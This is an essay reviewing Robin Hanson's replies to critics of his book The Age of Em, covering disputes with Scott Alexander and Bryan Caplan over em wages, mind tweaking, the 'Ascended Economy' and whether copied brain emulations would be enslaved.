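# Robin Hanson's replies to critics of The Age of Em

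## The scenario, its critics and Hanson's standard for judging the book

*The Age of Em* (2016) is a book by Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, about a future society in which computer emulations of human brains, which he calls "ems", do nearly all the work. Reviewers, most of them bloggers, disputed what ems would be like, whether his economics held up and whether any of it could happen. Hanson answered many of them on his blog, Overcoming Bias. His longest exchanges were with Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, and Bryan Caplan, a libertarian economist and Hanson's colleague.

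### What an em is

To make an em, someone scans a particular person's brain in fine detail and runs a model with the same connections on a computer. If the model is good enough, it turns inputs into outputs as the brain did, so the em has that person's memories and skills and behaves as that person would. Hanson assumes that brains remain too poorly understood to redesign, so engineers can make little more than "tweaks", small changes comparable to the effect of a drug. He also assumes that when ems arrive, other kinds of AI are less than halfway to human ability, so employers want em labour.

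Most of what is strange about the scenario follows from ems being software, which is easy to copy. *Book Review*, Alexander's long review of 28 May 2016, gives the example of Google with a thousand vacancies for programmers. Google needs to find only one very good, very hard-working programmer and copy her a thousand times. Employers would therefore draw on a tiny number of people. Hanson expects most wages to go to about a thousand "clans", each consisting of all the copies descended from one scanned person, and he thinks typical ems would be about as elite as today's billionaires and Olympic gold medallists. Many copies would be "spurs", made for a short task and then ended or retired.

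Ems can also run at different speeds, at a cost roughly proportional to the speed. Hanson's typical working em runs a thousand times faster than a biological human, so it experiences a thousand years in each calendar year. Running slowly is cheap. Alexander gives an example in which a year at normal human speed costs $100. An em with $10 in savings could slow to a thousandth of that speed, which would cost 10 cents a year, and pay for it forever from 1% interest. It would then experience about a week every twenty years.

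Because ems are so easy to copy, Hanson expects wages to fall to near subsistence, which for an em means the cost of its hardware, energy and other upkeep. Biological humans can't compete at those wages, but they start out owning the assets from which the em economy grows, and he hopes they will live on their investments like comfortable retirees. In his scenario, the era lasts a year or two, which the ems experience as millennia.

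### The order of the exchange

Nearly all the substance dates from mid-2016:

- In late May, Hanson answered the first blog reviews in *4 Age of Em Web Reviews*. He answered Alexander separately in *Alexander on Age of Em*.
- On 1 June, the day the hardback came out, Caplan posted his praise in *What's Right in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*. Hanson then surveyed the reviews so far in *Age of Em Criticism*.
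- Later in June, Caplan set out ten objections in *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, Hanson went through them in *Caplan on Age of Em*, and Caplan came back with *The Age of Em: Reply to Robin*. By 16 June the two were arguing about how to grade the book.
- By July the subject was slavery. Hanson posted a quick review of the scholarly literature, and on 3 July the economic historian Bradley Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, called some of its statements simply wrong. Caplan (2016) restated his reasoning later that month and Hanson took stock in *Caplan Debate Status*.
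- In October, Hanson and Caplan debated in public at the Soho Forum.

Hanson replied to critics much less after that. *Fuller on Age of Em* discusses two academic reviews, one by Baum and one by Steve Fuller. The paperback followed in June 2018, and its preface, which Hanson posted as *Age of Em Paperback*, lists five new sections: Anthropomorphize, Motivation, Slavery, Foom (slang for an AI that improves itself explosively) and After Ems. Critics had raised motivation, slavery and explosive AI in 2016, so the revision mostly continued old arguments.

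### What Hanson asked critics to score

Hanson assumes that cheap ems are the next great social change and applies standard academic theory to that assumption, field by field. Alexander quotes him as expecting at least 30% of future situations to be "usefully informed" by the analysis if his key assumptions hold, and at least 10% without that condition. If the analysis is worth nothing when the assumptions fail, those figures suggest about a one-in-three chance that the assumptions hold, though both figures are lower bounds. Hanson made a more modest unconditional claim in the 2018 preface, where he gave at least a 5% chance that something like ems would be the first human-level machine intelligence and that he was mostly right about what follows. He argued that if twenty books on the future are worth having, so is one good book on a 5% scenario.

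Hanson gave some disagreements more weight than others. In his reply to Alexander, he separated the book's main subject, what would happen if cheap ems came next, from two side questions on which he claimed less expertise: how likely that is, and how good the resulting world would be. He said that Alexander accepted nearly everything on the main subject. That seems to overstate their agreement, because Alexander feared that employers would soon tweak ems until they could think of nothing but their work, which is a forecast of what would happen as well as a complaint about its value.

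In *My Questions For Bryan*, Hanson made his standard explicit. He asked Caplan to imagine giving the same task to a large sample of tenured social scientists, and to say where Hanson would rank among them for accuracy and for the number of forecasts. Accuracy meant consistency with simple, widely accepted theory, given the premises. Hanson said this was a different standard from whether Caplan himself believed a forecast.

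Caplan (2016) placed Hanson at the 20th percentile for accuracy and at the 99th or higher for quantity. He argued that everything depends on which people get emulated, and that no standard theory covers this. If firms chose unusually robot-like humans for copying and then enslaved the copies, he reckoned, the book got at least nine details in ten wrong. Hanson was astonished. He listed results that he could not see how em personality would affect at all: low wages, the length of careers, the effect of traffic congestion on city size, the use of spurs, and the savings from training a few copies and then using many.

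Hanson challenged Caplan to check five random pages. Caplan did, and revised his verdict to "only 80% wrong". Hanson tallied Caplan's specific objections and got 63%, half of which rested on Caplan's view of ems as literally robot-like. By that count, Caplan judged about a third of the material wrong for other reasons, such as his doubt that virtual meetings would produce giant cities when telecommuting has done so little.

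The audit doesn't settle much. Five pages is a tiny sample, and Caplan drew them only from the parts on economics, organization and sociology, leaving out the physics chapters, where em personality matters least. He also judged many passages by what he expected to happen, the standard Hanson had asked him to put aside. Still, Caplan found a gap in the method. Hanson's list of safe results comes from economics and engineering. The chapters on love, religion and identity do depend on who gets copied, and nobody can "apply the consensus" there without first choosing those people.

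### The wider run of reviews

The survey post fairly represents the book's reception. Journalists at the Financial Times, the Guardian and Reason mostly described the book or used it as a starting point for other topics. The economist Tyler Cowen liked it more as indirect commentary on the present than as a forecast. Anders Sandberg, a futurist and computational neuroscientist, wanted more support for the idea that emulation is plausible, and the physicist Richard Jones rejected almost everything except the physics. Hanson concluded that the reviews gave readers reason to distrust his emphasis at times, but no strong reason to think the book wasn't worth reading. Caplan and Henry Farrell later judged it more harshly. Farrell enjoyed the book but, in *The Age of Em Won't Happen* (2016), agreed with Cowen that the future it describes would not arrive.

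Some reviewers doubted that anyone could do this sort of forecasting. Neerav Kingsland, an education reformer, asked whether a hunter-gatherer could have predicted the industrial world. Hanson replied that today's sciences explain past farming and foraging societies fairly well, so they evidently apply outside our era. This gives his case some support, but explaining a past society from its records is much easier than predicting a future one without any. Alexander checked one of Hanson's examples of successful long-range forecasting, a 1900 article by the engineer John Watkins, and judged only eight of its 28 predictions even somewhat correct. Hanson mentioned the complaint in his survey but did not answer it there.

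Sarah O'Connor of the Financial Times found some forecasts old-fashioned, such as the claim that male ems would prefer youthful good looks and female ems wealth and status. Hanson answered that he had cited a literature on this. His answer is partly fair, because a copied brain would keep its tastes and an old-fashioned forecast can still be true. But research on ordinary people may not apply to a thousand exceptional ones. Hanson also complicates the forecast in his chapter summaries, where he writes that most ems are subjectively 50 or older, that gender differences weaken with age, and that everyone in virtual reality is spectacularly good-looking.

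### Would wages fall so low?

The most substantial of the smaller disputes was about em wages. The economist Peter St Onge thought they would be about ten billion times subsistence, because running an em would cost so little. Kingsland suggested that copying yourself might become taboo, like teenage pregnancy.

The argument for low wages rests on the profit from copying ems. If an em costs $1 an hour to run and earns $10, anyone with hardware can make $9 an hour by running another copy, so people keep adding copies. Each extra worker adds a little less to output than the one before (economists call this addition the marginal product of labour), and copying stops being profitable only when the wage has fallen to about $1 an hour. Cheap upkeep therefore doesn't protect wages, because it lowers the level to which they fall. To rebut this, St Onge would need to explain why extra workers would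 stay valuable however many there were, or why the copying would stop sooner. Hanson made the point rather curtly, guessing that St Onge couldn't imagine very low marginal productivity.

Kingsland did offer a reason for the copying to stop, which was a taboo against it. Hanson answered that wages would have to fall if ems broke the taboo even as often as teenagers become pregnant. In the survey post he added that for most of the time before the industrial era, taboos against having children did not keep marginal productivity from being very low. This historical comparison probably understates his case, because farming populations took generations to grow, whereas one willing em could be copied to fill every vacancy in a trade at once. A taboo on copying would therefore need almost perfect obedience.

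Hanson grants in the book that strong global coordination to regulate copying could keep wages up, but says that it would need surveillance that is hard to manage. A passage that Caplan quotes from the book adds another condition for wages to fall, which is that ems have not organized to avoid competing with one another. A clan that was alone in its trade could demand higher wages, but Hanson expects there to be too many rivals for that by the time a thousand people have been scanned and a thousand useful tweaks exist. Caplan, his harshest critic, agreed with him about wages. He called the Malthusian model, in which population grows until wages reach subsistence, a colossal failure for biological humans over recent centuries, but thought it would finally hold for ems.

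Peter McCluskey, a private investor, pointed out in his review of 24 May 2016 that life "near" subsistence would be very different at 1% above it than at 50% above it. Hanson admitted that he had not estimated the figure because he lacked a strong basis for doing so. He then guessed that the productivity gap between workers at the 90th and 10th percentiles, now about a factor of 2 in the United States, would shrink to 1.1 or 1.2, which might leave a typical em two spare hours a day. A comment under McCluskey's review, evidently Hanson's, gives 10% above subsistence as typical. The chapter summaries state only that almost all wages fall to within a factor of four of hardware and utility costs, so McCluskey drew a much more precise claim from Hanson than the book contains.

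### Caplan on language and emphasis

Hanson judged that six of Caplan's ten objections were mainly about language. The most serious of them concerns philosophy of mind. Hanson says he leaves aside whether ems are conscious and asks only how they would live. Caplan thought this was a pretence and that the book tacitly assumes ems are as human as anyone. His evidence was how little of the book covers biological humans, whom most readers would call their own descendants. In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em: A Succinct Assessment*, he put their share at about 2% of the book and said a real agnostic would have given them half.

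Hanson replied that the book would be unreadable without the usual vocabulary for people. He also said that very little happens to biological humans during the era, so equal treatment would mean a very short book. Caplan called this second claim bizarre, since biological humans become fabulously rich people of leisure almost overnight. He asked how happy they are, how many children they have, and what becomes of religion and party politics.

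Hanson has the stronger argument on the forecasts. His predictions require ems to behave like the people they copy, whether or not they feel anything. The era also ends after a year or two, too soon for family size to change much. But in his closing chapters he also evaluates the em world, and finds that it does well by utilitarian criteria because so many creatures in it find their lives worth living. Counting them this way is meaningful only if ems are conscious, so Caplan's charge is correct here.

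Caplan also objected to calling biological humans "marginalized". He said nobody would use that word for foragers if they owned 90% of the industrial world's assets. Hanson answered that he had borrowed the language of his audiences, who complained about humans leaving the centre of the action even when they understood that humans could own most of the em world for a while. Caplan thought such worries silly, since nobody pities General Motors' majority shareholders for not assembling cars. The dispute over the word reflects a factual disagreement about future ownership. Hanson expects the human share of wealth to dwindle to a small fraction, because humans invest worse and spend more. Caplan expects humans to own everything, including the ems. A similar dispute over wording arose at the Soho Forum, where the motion was that robots will eventually "dominate the world". According to Caplan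 (2016), Hanson took "dominate" to mean roughly "be the most important part of", held that tractors already dominate agriculture, and denied that Mark Zuckerberg dominates Facebook.

The argument over the word "conservative" had less substance. Hanson links poverty with farmer values (work, duty, hierarchy) and wealth with forager values (leisure, autonomy), and he called the farmer values conservative. Caplan objected that conservatism in the ordinary sense is almost uncorrelated with income. Hanson replied that he had explained his sense of the word at length, but conceded that he had not pointed out its other senses. Caplan's own view, that rich societies are more liberal socially and more conservative economically, is consistent with most of Hanson's claim.

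Caplan's last complaint of this kind was about tone. Hanson had told readers alarmed by subsistence wages that it was "worth remembering" that almost all animals, and almost all humans until a few centuries ago, lived at subsistence level. Caplan asked whether this would comfort a middle-class parent whose child faced the same fate. Hanson answered that he was offering a consideration and that it wasn't his job to make readers like the future. Caplan called this a motte-and-bailey, the trick of retreating to a modest claim when attacked and returning to the bold one afterwards. In the 2018 preface, Hanson explained that he didn't say whether he loved or hated the em world because he didn't want critics to be able to dismiss the analysis as biased. His website for the book, however, includes the statement that to most ems "it seems good to be an em".

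## Would competition leave ems with leisure, love or lives of value?

Whether an em's life would be good depends on how much of the person is left after competition among employers. In the book's *Introduction*, Hanson describes ems who are recognisably like us. They have friends and lovers, feel pride and shame, and love their jobs. Nearly all fall near the range of human variation, though they are less sexual than people today, more religious, more often married and much more devoted to work. They work hard for half or more of their waking hours. Alexander doubted that competition would leave even this much of the person.

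### From ems to cogs

Alexander begins with premises that are mostly Hanson's own. The em world is very competitive, so any change that gets more work out of an em will spread, and engineers can tweak em minds. Alexander expects these tweaks to be far more powerful than today's psychiatric drugs, because an em has no body to suffer side effects and an engineer could target a single small region of the brain. Research would also go faster. Today it is hard to open and alter a living brain without killing the patient, and governments object to people who try. With ems, researchers could run a randomised trial on thousands of copies of one person and reload any copy that died.

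Hanson suggested in the book that ems might suppress their sexuality, perhaps with an on-off switch, and that many of the most productive ems would accept this. He only called this possible, but Alexander expected it to happen almost as soon as the Age of Em began, pointing out that a high enough dose of the antidepressant Paxil already suppresses sexuality today.

Alexander then added two tweaks of his own. The first is stimulants such as Adderall, which keep people's minds on the task. Their main drawbacks are addiction and damage to health, which hardly matter for software with a backup, so an employer would have no reason not to dose everyone all the time. Alexander mentions a song by Zack Davis about an em who drafts contracts, and says that if this em started wondering about philosophy at work, the boss would just raise his dose rather than end him. The second tweak is "wireheading",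 direct control of the brain's reward centre. Alexander was surprised that Hanson had written a book about emulated minds without using the word. Questions about leisure would become irrelevant if ems controlled their own reward centres, but Alexander thought they would be worse off than slaves if their bosses did. A boss who used both tweaks could have workers who never think, or want to think, about anything except their task.

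Alexander also didn't expect moral disgust to prevent this. Employers in Hanson's scenario can already ignore the 99% of people who find a practice horrifying, because they copy the 1% who don't. (Caplan also feared mindlessly obedient workers, but he thought employers would get them by choosing docile people to copy.) Alexander concluded that a world of fully tweaked ems would not differ in any interesting way from a world of machines. He wasn't sure what it would mean for such ems to be conscious, since they would do nothing interesting with their consciousness.

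Most of this follows if the most heavily altered worker is also the most productive one. Alexander gives little argument for that beyond inferring it from what stimulants do for concentration, which is only part of being good at a job.

### The Ascended Economy

Alexander calls the end point the Ascended Economy, an idea he credits loosely to the writer Nick Land. His example is a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor believes in technology, the workers have families to support, the chief executive wants a yacht, and a suburban mother uses the car to drive her child to soccer practice. Then the company replaces its workers with robots, its inventor with a genetic algorithm and its chief executive with business software. Each replacement raises profits. Next, banks that exist only to increase their own value replace the human shareholders, and the batteries go into trucks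 that carry raw materials to similar companies. Once every company is like this, the economy can keep growing, perhaps into space, without benefiting anyone. Alexander saw the em economy as an early stage of this process, one that uses stripped-down humans because it can't yet make robots.

Many readers questioned the idea, so Scott Alexander tried to work it out in a follow-up Slate Star Codex post, *Ascended Economy?*. He imagines one company that turns steel into mining robots and another that uses mining robots to produce steel. Each accepts the other's product as payment, so the two could keep trading and expanding until they filled the universe with steel and robots that nobody wanted.

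He then concedes most of the objection. The first companies had to sell to humans, the next ones sold to those companies, and so on, so every firm ought to trace back to some human demand. Nobody has a reason to pay for a closed loop of companies. If funds own companies and other funds own those funds, there should also be human shareholders at the bottom (he adds "is this right?" in brackets). But companies could still lose touch with human demand by accident. With a hundred layers of companies between a mine and a consumer, each serving the next slightly wrongly, the mine might end up doing something no human cares about. His real-life example is a plan to build floating platforms halfway between New York and London, so that traders can exploit the time light takes to cross the Atlantic.

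The economist Robert Murphy objected on his blog Consulting by RPM (2016) that somebody in the loop has to own the iron ore, and if humans own it, the robots can't multiply without their consent. That seems right, but it doesn't help if humans stop owning most things, and Hanson expects the human share of wealth to dwindle. The rest would presumably belong to ems and their clans. If those ems want only to work, the argument that companies must ultimately serve somebody's wishes is much weaker. So Alexander may have conceded too much in the case of ems.

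Near the end of the follow-up to his review, Scott Alexander says he doesn't expect the Ascended Economy to happen. He expects a superintelligent AI to emerge suddenly from a laboratory before anyone can build an economy around such machines. He would expect the Ascended Economy if he kept Hanson's assumptions about slow AI progress and fast growth but dropped human-like ems as an important part of the workforce. He also isn't sure it would be so terrible. In the review, he suggests that an economy without conscious thought, or with only permanently contented workers, might be morally neutral, while biological humans lived off their investments in something like Amish enclaves.

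Hanson doesn't appear to have answered Alexander's follow-up. His reply to Alexander quotes only the review, and it discusses the ems' minds but not whom the economy would serve.

### Hanson's defence of the working mind

Hanson answered that Alexander valued leisure over work so strongly that he couldn't see people who concentrate on their work as human, conscious or morally important. He found this ironic, because Alexander had a demanding full-time job as a psychiatrist and also wrote long, careful essays. Hanson thought an em economy would copy such a person almost unchanged, and doubted that drugs to make him forget sex and stay on task would make him substantially more productive. He also said that most of the people we admire are workaholics, and he couldn't believe that most of us would find no value in ems like them.

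This doesn't fully answer Alexander. He feared workers who were incapable of thinking about anything but work, whereas admired workaholics also have ambitions, grudges and opinions about politics. Alexander's own example even counts slightly against Hanson, because Alexander wrote those essays in his time off. A clinic that ran copies of him and paid only for psychiatry would have a reason to suppress the urge to write them.

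Hanson's better argument is that our mental habits exist because they helped our ancestors compete, so it makes more sense to repair and reuse them than to throw them out. A wandering mind neglects the immediate task but notices hidden problems and opportunities. Workers who only do what is in front of them often lose out to colleagues who build relationships and play office politics, and love and sex can help with those relationships. Breaks also raise output, and the gain doesn't seem to depend much on how motivated the worker is.

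This means Alexander would have to show that a more focused worker is also a better one over a whole career. But the argument protects love and leisure only as far as they are profitable. Hanson is open about this in the *Introduction*, where he suggests that ems who become depressed or lovesick may be reverted to a version from before the trouble began, and that older copies may arrange an em's long-term romance.

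### What happens to the breaks

The book gives numbers for only one part of this argument, breaks, and Alexander quotes them in his review. Mental fatigue lowers performance by about 0.1% per minute, and rest restores about 1% per minute. An hour of work therefore lowers performance by 6%, which takes six minutes of rest to recover. On these figures, about a tenth of the working day should go to breaks, with an hour or two between them.

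Suppose an em's performance falls in a straight line, so that after eight hours without a break it is at 52% of its rested level and has averaged 76%. An em who rests for six minutes after each hour averages 97% while working, or about 88% if we count the breaks as paid time. So breaks raise output even when the worker has no wish to stop.

But an employer could instead save a copy of a rested em, run the em for an hour, end it and start again from the saved copy. This would keep productivity at 97% all the time and produce a tenth more from the same hardware than an em who takes breaks. That is a large gain in an economy where, Hanson guesses, good and poor workers might not differ by much more than a tenth.

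In his review, Alexander describes how employers could have rested ems without giving each copy time off. In one example, a surgeon em sleeps properly once. Each morning the hospital loads a copy of the rested surgeon, lets it work until it is tired and has finished its current operation, then replaces it. He also imagines a "trunk" em who takes a holiday every day. Each morning the company makes a thousand copies of it, works them for 24 hours and deletes them. Every copy remembers a life of constant holidays, although 99.9% of the company's ems are at work.

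Hanson can hardly object, because he uses the fatigue figures in the same way. He concludes in the book that many em tasks will take about an hour and that many spurs will last about that long. He also expects most ems at any time to be spurs. So in his scenario much of the workforce never takes a break, though these ems remember having taken some. Breaks are therefore a weak reply to someone who fears that ems will have no leisure. Hanson does say that most ems remember much recent leisure, and perhaps a remembered holiday is worth something to the em. It costs the employer far less than giving each worker a holiday, since a thousand workers can remember the same one.

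The trick works only when a task leaves nothing worth remembering. A surgeon can start fresh each morning, but a manager who has to know what was said last week can't, and neither can a programmer halfway through learning a large system. Ems in jobs like these would still need rest, and they would gain most from wandering minds and good relations with colleagues. Employers would also copy spurs from them. A spur copied from a well-rounded person starts out well-rounded, which supports Hanson's picture. But an employer could tweak the spur right after copying it. Spurs look like the easiest ems to treat as Alexander feared, because an em that lives for one hour has little use for office politics and won't live long enough to suffer a stimulant's long-term harm.

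In his reply, Hanson doesn't address control of the reward centre, which was the worst thing on Alexander's list. He could have said that employers wouldn't need it, because they would already be choosing among the thousand most suitable people alive, who love their work. This is plausible, but a boss might still stimulate a worker's reward centre if it cost almost nothing and got a little more effort. Hanson could also have said that workers who got their satisfaction this way would stop noticing problems the boss hadn't thought of. That would fit well with his point about wandering minds and may be true of creative work, but it is harder to believe of an hour's routine work. The 2016 post is not his final account of why ems would work, since he later added a section on motivation to the paperback.

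### How far could anyone alter an em?

The dispute also depends on how much engineers could change ems. One of the assumptions McCluskey found most uncertain was that human-level intelligence is hard to understand. Hanson defended that assumption against Rafal Smigrodzki on a mailing list for futurists in June 2016.

Smigrodzki thought that ems could separate the memories and attitudes they cared about from the accumulated clutter, and discard the clutter. He argued that the brain consists of distinct modules and organises itself from a fairly small number of principles, so engineers would only have to learn those principles. As evidence he cited devices that move a limb using signals from a few hundred electrodes, bypassing the cerebellum and spinal cord.

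Hanson (2016), in *Critical take on The Age of Em*, compared the brain to old financial software. He said it would be very hard to extract a clean, general financial program from dozens of tangled, decades-old programs that do similar jobs if you had only their machine code and not the readable source code. When Smigrodzki objected that brains learn and financial programs don't, Hanson told him to imagine old statistical software instead. He said nobody knows that brains are more modular than ordinary software, that they embody only a few principles, or that all their parts use the same "language". He thought the limb devices were only one piece of evidence and didn't show much. Programmers have only limited success in cleaning up ageing software, and he expected the same with minds.

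This is a good argument against redesigning a mind, but it is in slight tension with his Overcoming Bias post *Reply to Jones on Ems*, where he says that brain scientists see familiar design principles in brains. Both can be true if the principles are familiar but the details are messy.

The argument that the brain's code is too tangled to improve is much less effective against Alexander. People discovered that Paxil dulls sexual desire without having to read that code. Such drugs come largely from trial and error, which ems would make easy. At a thousand times human speed, researchers could watch a tweak's effects over a subjective year in under nine hours. Most changes to tangled code would break something, perhaps including the useful side of a wandering mind, but researchers with backups could discard the failures and keep the rare success. A commenter on Hanson's reply to Alexander explained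 that if a modified em does the same work with 10% less processing power, its copies can take over an entire industry, and the researchers can live on the licence fees. Rewards like that would lead many people to search for such changes.

Hanson limited his claim to the early em era, saying only that he couldn't see thoughtless workers being the most productive then. He offered no long-term assurances and accepted that it was reasonable to worry about what we would lose. But ems would experience that era as millennia, with a subjective decade passing in less than four days, and they would be doing the brain research. Hanson might answer that he expects the em economy to grow more through population than through innovation, so brain science could be slow even by em standards. If he's right, his picture might hold for some subjective generations, but extending it over thousands of subjective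 years seems optimistic.

### Provincial values

Alexander also had an objection that would apply even if nobody tweaked anyone. Hanson asks readers who want to fight the em future to first try to see it as its residents would. Alexander replied that *Brave New World* also has little crime, plenty of food and full employment, and we still call it a dystopia. He admitted that it is hard to argue on utilitarian grounds against a world of people who are truly happy to work eighteen hours a day. But he asked whether someone could admit that their values are provincial and arbitrary and still defend them no matter what. He criticized people who approve of all future values in advance, because in practice they only imagine values slightly more progressive than their own.

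Hanson classified this as a forager attitude. In his account, social pressure made farmers act against their forager taste for leisure and autonomy. Industrial wealth then weakened that pressure, so rich societies drifted back toward forager ways, except at work, where he describes modern people as more like "hyper-farmers". Ems would be poor again, so he expects farmer values to return. He was already making this argument in 2010, when he suggested in the Overcoming Bias post *Forage vs Farm Future* that religious ems might find it easier to accept deletion when more efficient versions of themselves came along.

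Alexander already held a similar view of the past. In 2013 he argued that the left gains ground over time because technology makes societies safer and richer. Hanson later wrote on Overcoming Bias that much of this fitted his own theory. On either account, a world of subsistence wages should become sterner, but the two men disagree about whether that would be bad.

Calling Alexander's values forager values tells us where they may have come from, but it doesn't show that he is wrong to hold them, and farmer values have a history too. Hanson acknowledges this in a 2017 restatement of the theory on Overcoming Bias, writing that it isn't obvious to him whether the instincts of the left or the right are more helpful on average. His post on Alexander does mention larger numbers, more comfort and longer lives as compensation for the loss of forager ways, but Alexander didn't think they were enough.

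Hanson's stronger practical point is that defending your values against competition may be impossible. In the *Introduction* he argues that preventing selection from deciding the future would take global control over almost all reproduction, and that half-measures would favour whoever was best at evading them. He also describes people who accept that evolution will eventually favour other preferences but still want to act on their current ones while they have them. Alexander's position is similar but more defiant.

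Hanson made the same kind of argument to critics who thought ems would refuse to live as he described. Steven Poole of the Guardian had objected that people would see being scanned and having their bodies destroyed as murder, and that the first ems, having the same minds, might feel the same about being copied and ended. In *How Culturally Plastic?*, Hanson replied that foragers would have found farming behaviour just as unlikely, and that farmers would have been shocked by elections, skyscrapers and fifteen years of school. He argued that old values consistently gave way when they interfered with a new era's key activities. He applied this to McCluskey's doubt that governments would let anyone scan children. If most places banned it and a few allowed it, he said, the few would quickly dominate, and the rest would foresee this and drop their bans.

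History gives Hanson some support here, but his argument supports Alexander at least as much. It shows how competition could override what people value, but not whether the result is good. It also applies to reward centres. If a boss's control over them raises output, the cities that permit it will outgrow those that forbid it, and by Hanson's reasoning the others will end up permitting it too.

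## Would ems be docile slaves, and would humans be safe from them?

Alexander feared that employers would drug ems until they cared only about work. Caplan expected employers to copy docile people and own the copies. In June 2016 he argued this partly through rhetorical questions, such as why ems wouldn't mostly be copies of the most "robot-like" humans. Hanson complained that Caplan only pointed him to the literature on slavery instead of explaining his reasoning, so in July Caplan set out the argument in steps.

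### Caplan's argument

Caplan concluded that a large majority of ems would probably be "effectively slaves with little human personality". He reasoned as follows:

1. Most people wouldn't see ems as human, so the law wouldn't either. Empathy evolved mainly to help humans cooperate with each other, and we feel only a little of it for other animals.
2. At the start, humans decide whose brains to copy and what conditions the copies wake up in. If morality and law don't stop them, they will do whatever pays, and slavery will be an option.
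3. Apart from those barriers, owners have only one selfish reason not to treat workers as slaves, which is that they don't know how much each worker can do.
4. Copying removes that reason. An owner can make a few dozen copies of an em, give them life-or-death incentives, see what they achieve, and then demand as much from every other copy under threat of horrible pain.
5. Human control would last. As the em economy grows, kindness to ems costs more and more, and ems bred for docility like farm animals won't organise a rebellion.

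Caplan explained the third step with an example in his June rejoinder. An owner who threatens to execute every slave below the 90th percentile of output will have to kill 90% of them. Owners who don't know how much their slaves can produce end up punishing people who are doing their best, and Caplan thought this was why past slave owners also offered rewards. Copies of one em all have the same natural ability, so their owner could set a harsh but achievable quota.

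Caplan considered this a great outcome because humans would be fabulously rich and safe. He doesn't believe ems would be conscious, so he thinks they would feel no pain. Threats could still work on an unconscious em, since it would react to them as the original person would.

### Would people treat ems as human?

Hanson came to think that the disagreement was largely about sympathy. After a lunch with Caplan, he tried to state his colleague's view in *My Caplan Turing Test*. On that view, sympathy, even between strangers, has a huge influence on society, and firms would treat workers much more harshly without it. Caplan accepted most of this, but not the suggestion that without sympathy the United States would invade and enslave Canada. He expected people to treat ems worse than other mammals and more like videogame characters.

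Hanson's first answer was that early scans would destroy the brain. In *The Future of Slavery*, he expects the first ems to come from well-paid volunteers at the peak of their careers, in a world that forbids slavery. Either these people see ems as human and expect good treatment, or someone has to kill them against their will to scan them. This is a good reply to Caplan's second step, which overlooks the bargaining power of the person being scanned. A successful surgeon, for example, could refuse to be scanned until a contract protected her copies.

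But the contract would protect only some ems. Hanson expects scans of promising children to follow soon, and children can't bargain. He also admits that attitudes to slavery could change. Mind thieves wouldn't need the original's consent, and in his chapter summaries Hanson lists slavery among the reasons most ems fear mind theft.

In *Human Seems Low Dimensional* (July 2017), Hanson cited a 2007 study in *Science* in which 2,400 people compared 13 characters, including a baby, a dog, a dead woman, God and a robot, on 18 mental capacities. One factor, "experience", covered capacities such as pain, joy and consciousness and explained 88% of the variation. A second, "agency", explained 8%. People also wanted to avoid harming the characters they rated higher on experience. Hanson inferred that we place things on a simple scale from less to more human, and that what a creature is made of matters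 little. He argued that an em could talk better than most humans and would soon convince them that it had feelings. He offered to bet $10,000 at even odds that a larger survey, with characters like the robots in the television series *Westworld*, would show this.

Caplan (2017) declined the bet. He said survey answers wouldn't predict how people behave, since most people who speak up for vegetarianism still eat meat. He offered instead to bet that no country of more than 10 million people would let an AI quit its job whenever it wanted. A few days later, after studying the paper, Caplan (2017) pointed out that the robot had scored almost zero on experience, below the dead woman. He would have bet up to $500 that an em would score below 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1.

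The survey can't settle this, because its robot wasn't an em and nobody has ever met a machine that remembers working with them. Even if Hanson is right about how people would answer, it may not help the ems much, since slave owners in the past could see that their slaves talked, suffered and loved their children, and still kept them as slaves.

### How common and how profitable was slavery?

Hanson read about the economics of slavery and wrote that slaves were usually a minority even where slavery was common. He put them at about 10% of the population in the Roman Empire and the US South, and at 0.3% of the world's population today, with most of today's slaves in debt bondage.

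The economic historian Bradley Hansen objected that the southern figure was wrong. Slaves were at least 25% of the population in Tennessee and as much as 57% in South Carolina. Hanson had also written that white men fathered only 1–2% of slave babies. Hansen replied that nobody knows the figure, and that in one analysis of interviews with former slaves, as many as 10% of those interviewed by an African American said their father was white. He also found it odd to count indentured servants as temporary slaves. Hanson had suggested that failures in credit markets might explain why southern slaves weren't turned into debtors, but Hansen pointed to research on the well-developed credit markets that helped planters buy slaves.

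The last correction may matter most for ems. Hanson lists better credit markets among the things that discourage slavery and expects them to keep improving in the em era, but in the South good credit helped slavery grow.

Whether em slavery would be profitable matters more than the population figures, despite the attention both men give those figures. Most slaves in history were captured in war, and their numbers usually dwindled until the next war, because raising slave children was too slow an investment. Ems don't have this limit because they can be copied. Hanson concedes that if the law allowed slavery and somebody enslaved even one productive em, its copies could fill a whole slave sector.

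Slave owners can profit by keeping the wages a free worker would have earned, or by using fear to get more work done. Caplan relied on the first when he said that modern slaves would earn their owners much more than free workers do, because a worker's ability to quit greatly affects who gets the money. But if em wages fall to near subsistence, as Hanson expects, a free em would cost barely more than a slave. Hanson argues in his book that this removes most of the profit from owning ems. In that case, Caplan's argument works only if fear makes ems more productive.

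His main example was Stalin's nuclear scientists, who worked under threat of execution and quickly built a bomb. He accepted that Soviet and Nazi slave labourers were normally unproductive, but said the purpose of the camps was to crush enemies. He also dismissed Hanson's evidence that threats only help with routine physical work, because it comes from workers who were free to quit. That objection is fair, but one bomb project is weak evidence that threats help with skilled work, and the Americans who built the first bomb didn't need the threat of execution.

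Hanson thinks whether ems would be docile slaves depends on their jobs. In his survey, owners used pain and close control mostly for simple work such as rowing, mining silver or picking cotton. Slaves with complex jobs had more freedom, and some kept part of their earnings and eventually bought their freedom. He expects harsh control to suit a few em jobs, but most to be complex.

### What the boss can't see

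In *Oarsman Pay Parable*, Hanson explains why complexity matters by imagining a boss who wants galley oarsmen to row hard. If the boss can watch each man, he can whip anyone who slacks. If he sees only the ship's speed, he has to punish everyone or no one. If he learns only when the ship arrived, the result depends so much on wind and luck that a man gains little by rowing harder. Harsher punishment strengthens the incentive, but if chance affects the result enough, even the harshest punishment fails to make the men row hard.

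The boss may also not know how hard each man can row. To avoid punishing men for failing to do the impossible, he has to leave most of them some slack. Economists call this an information rent, the extra pay or ease that workers get because they know something the boss doesn't. A ship's captain gets more of it than an oarsman. He chooses a route according to the weather and the pirates and decides whether to wait in port for more cargo, and an owner on shore can't easily tell his bad decisions from bad luck.

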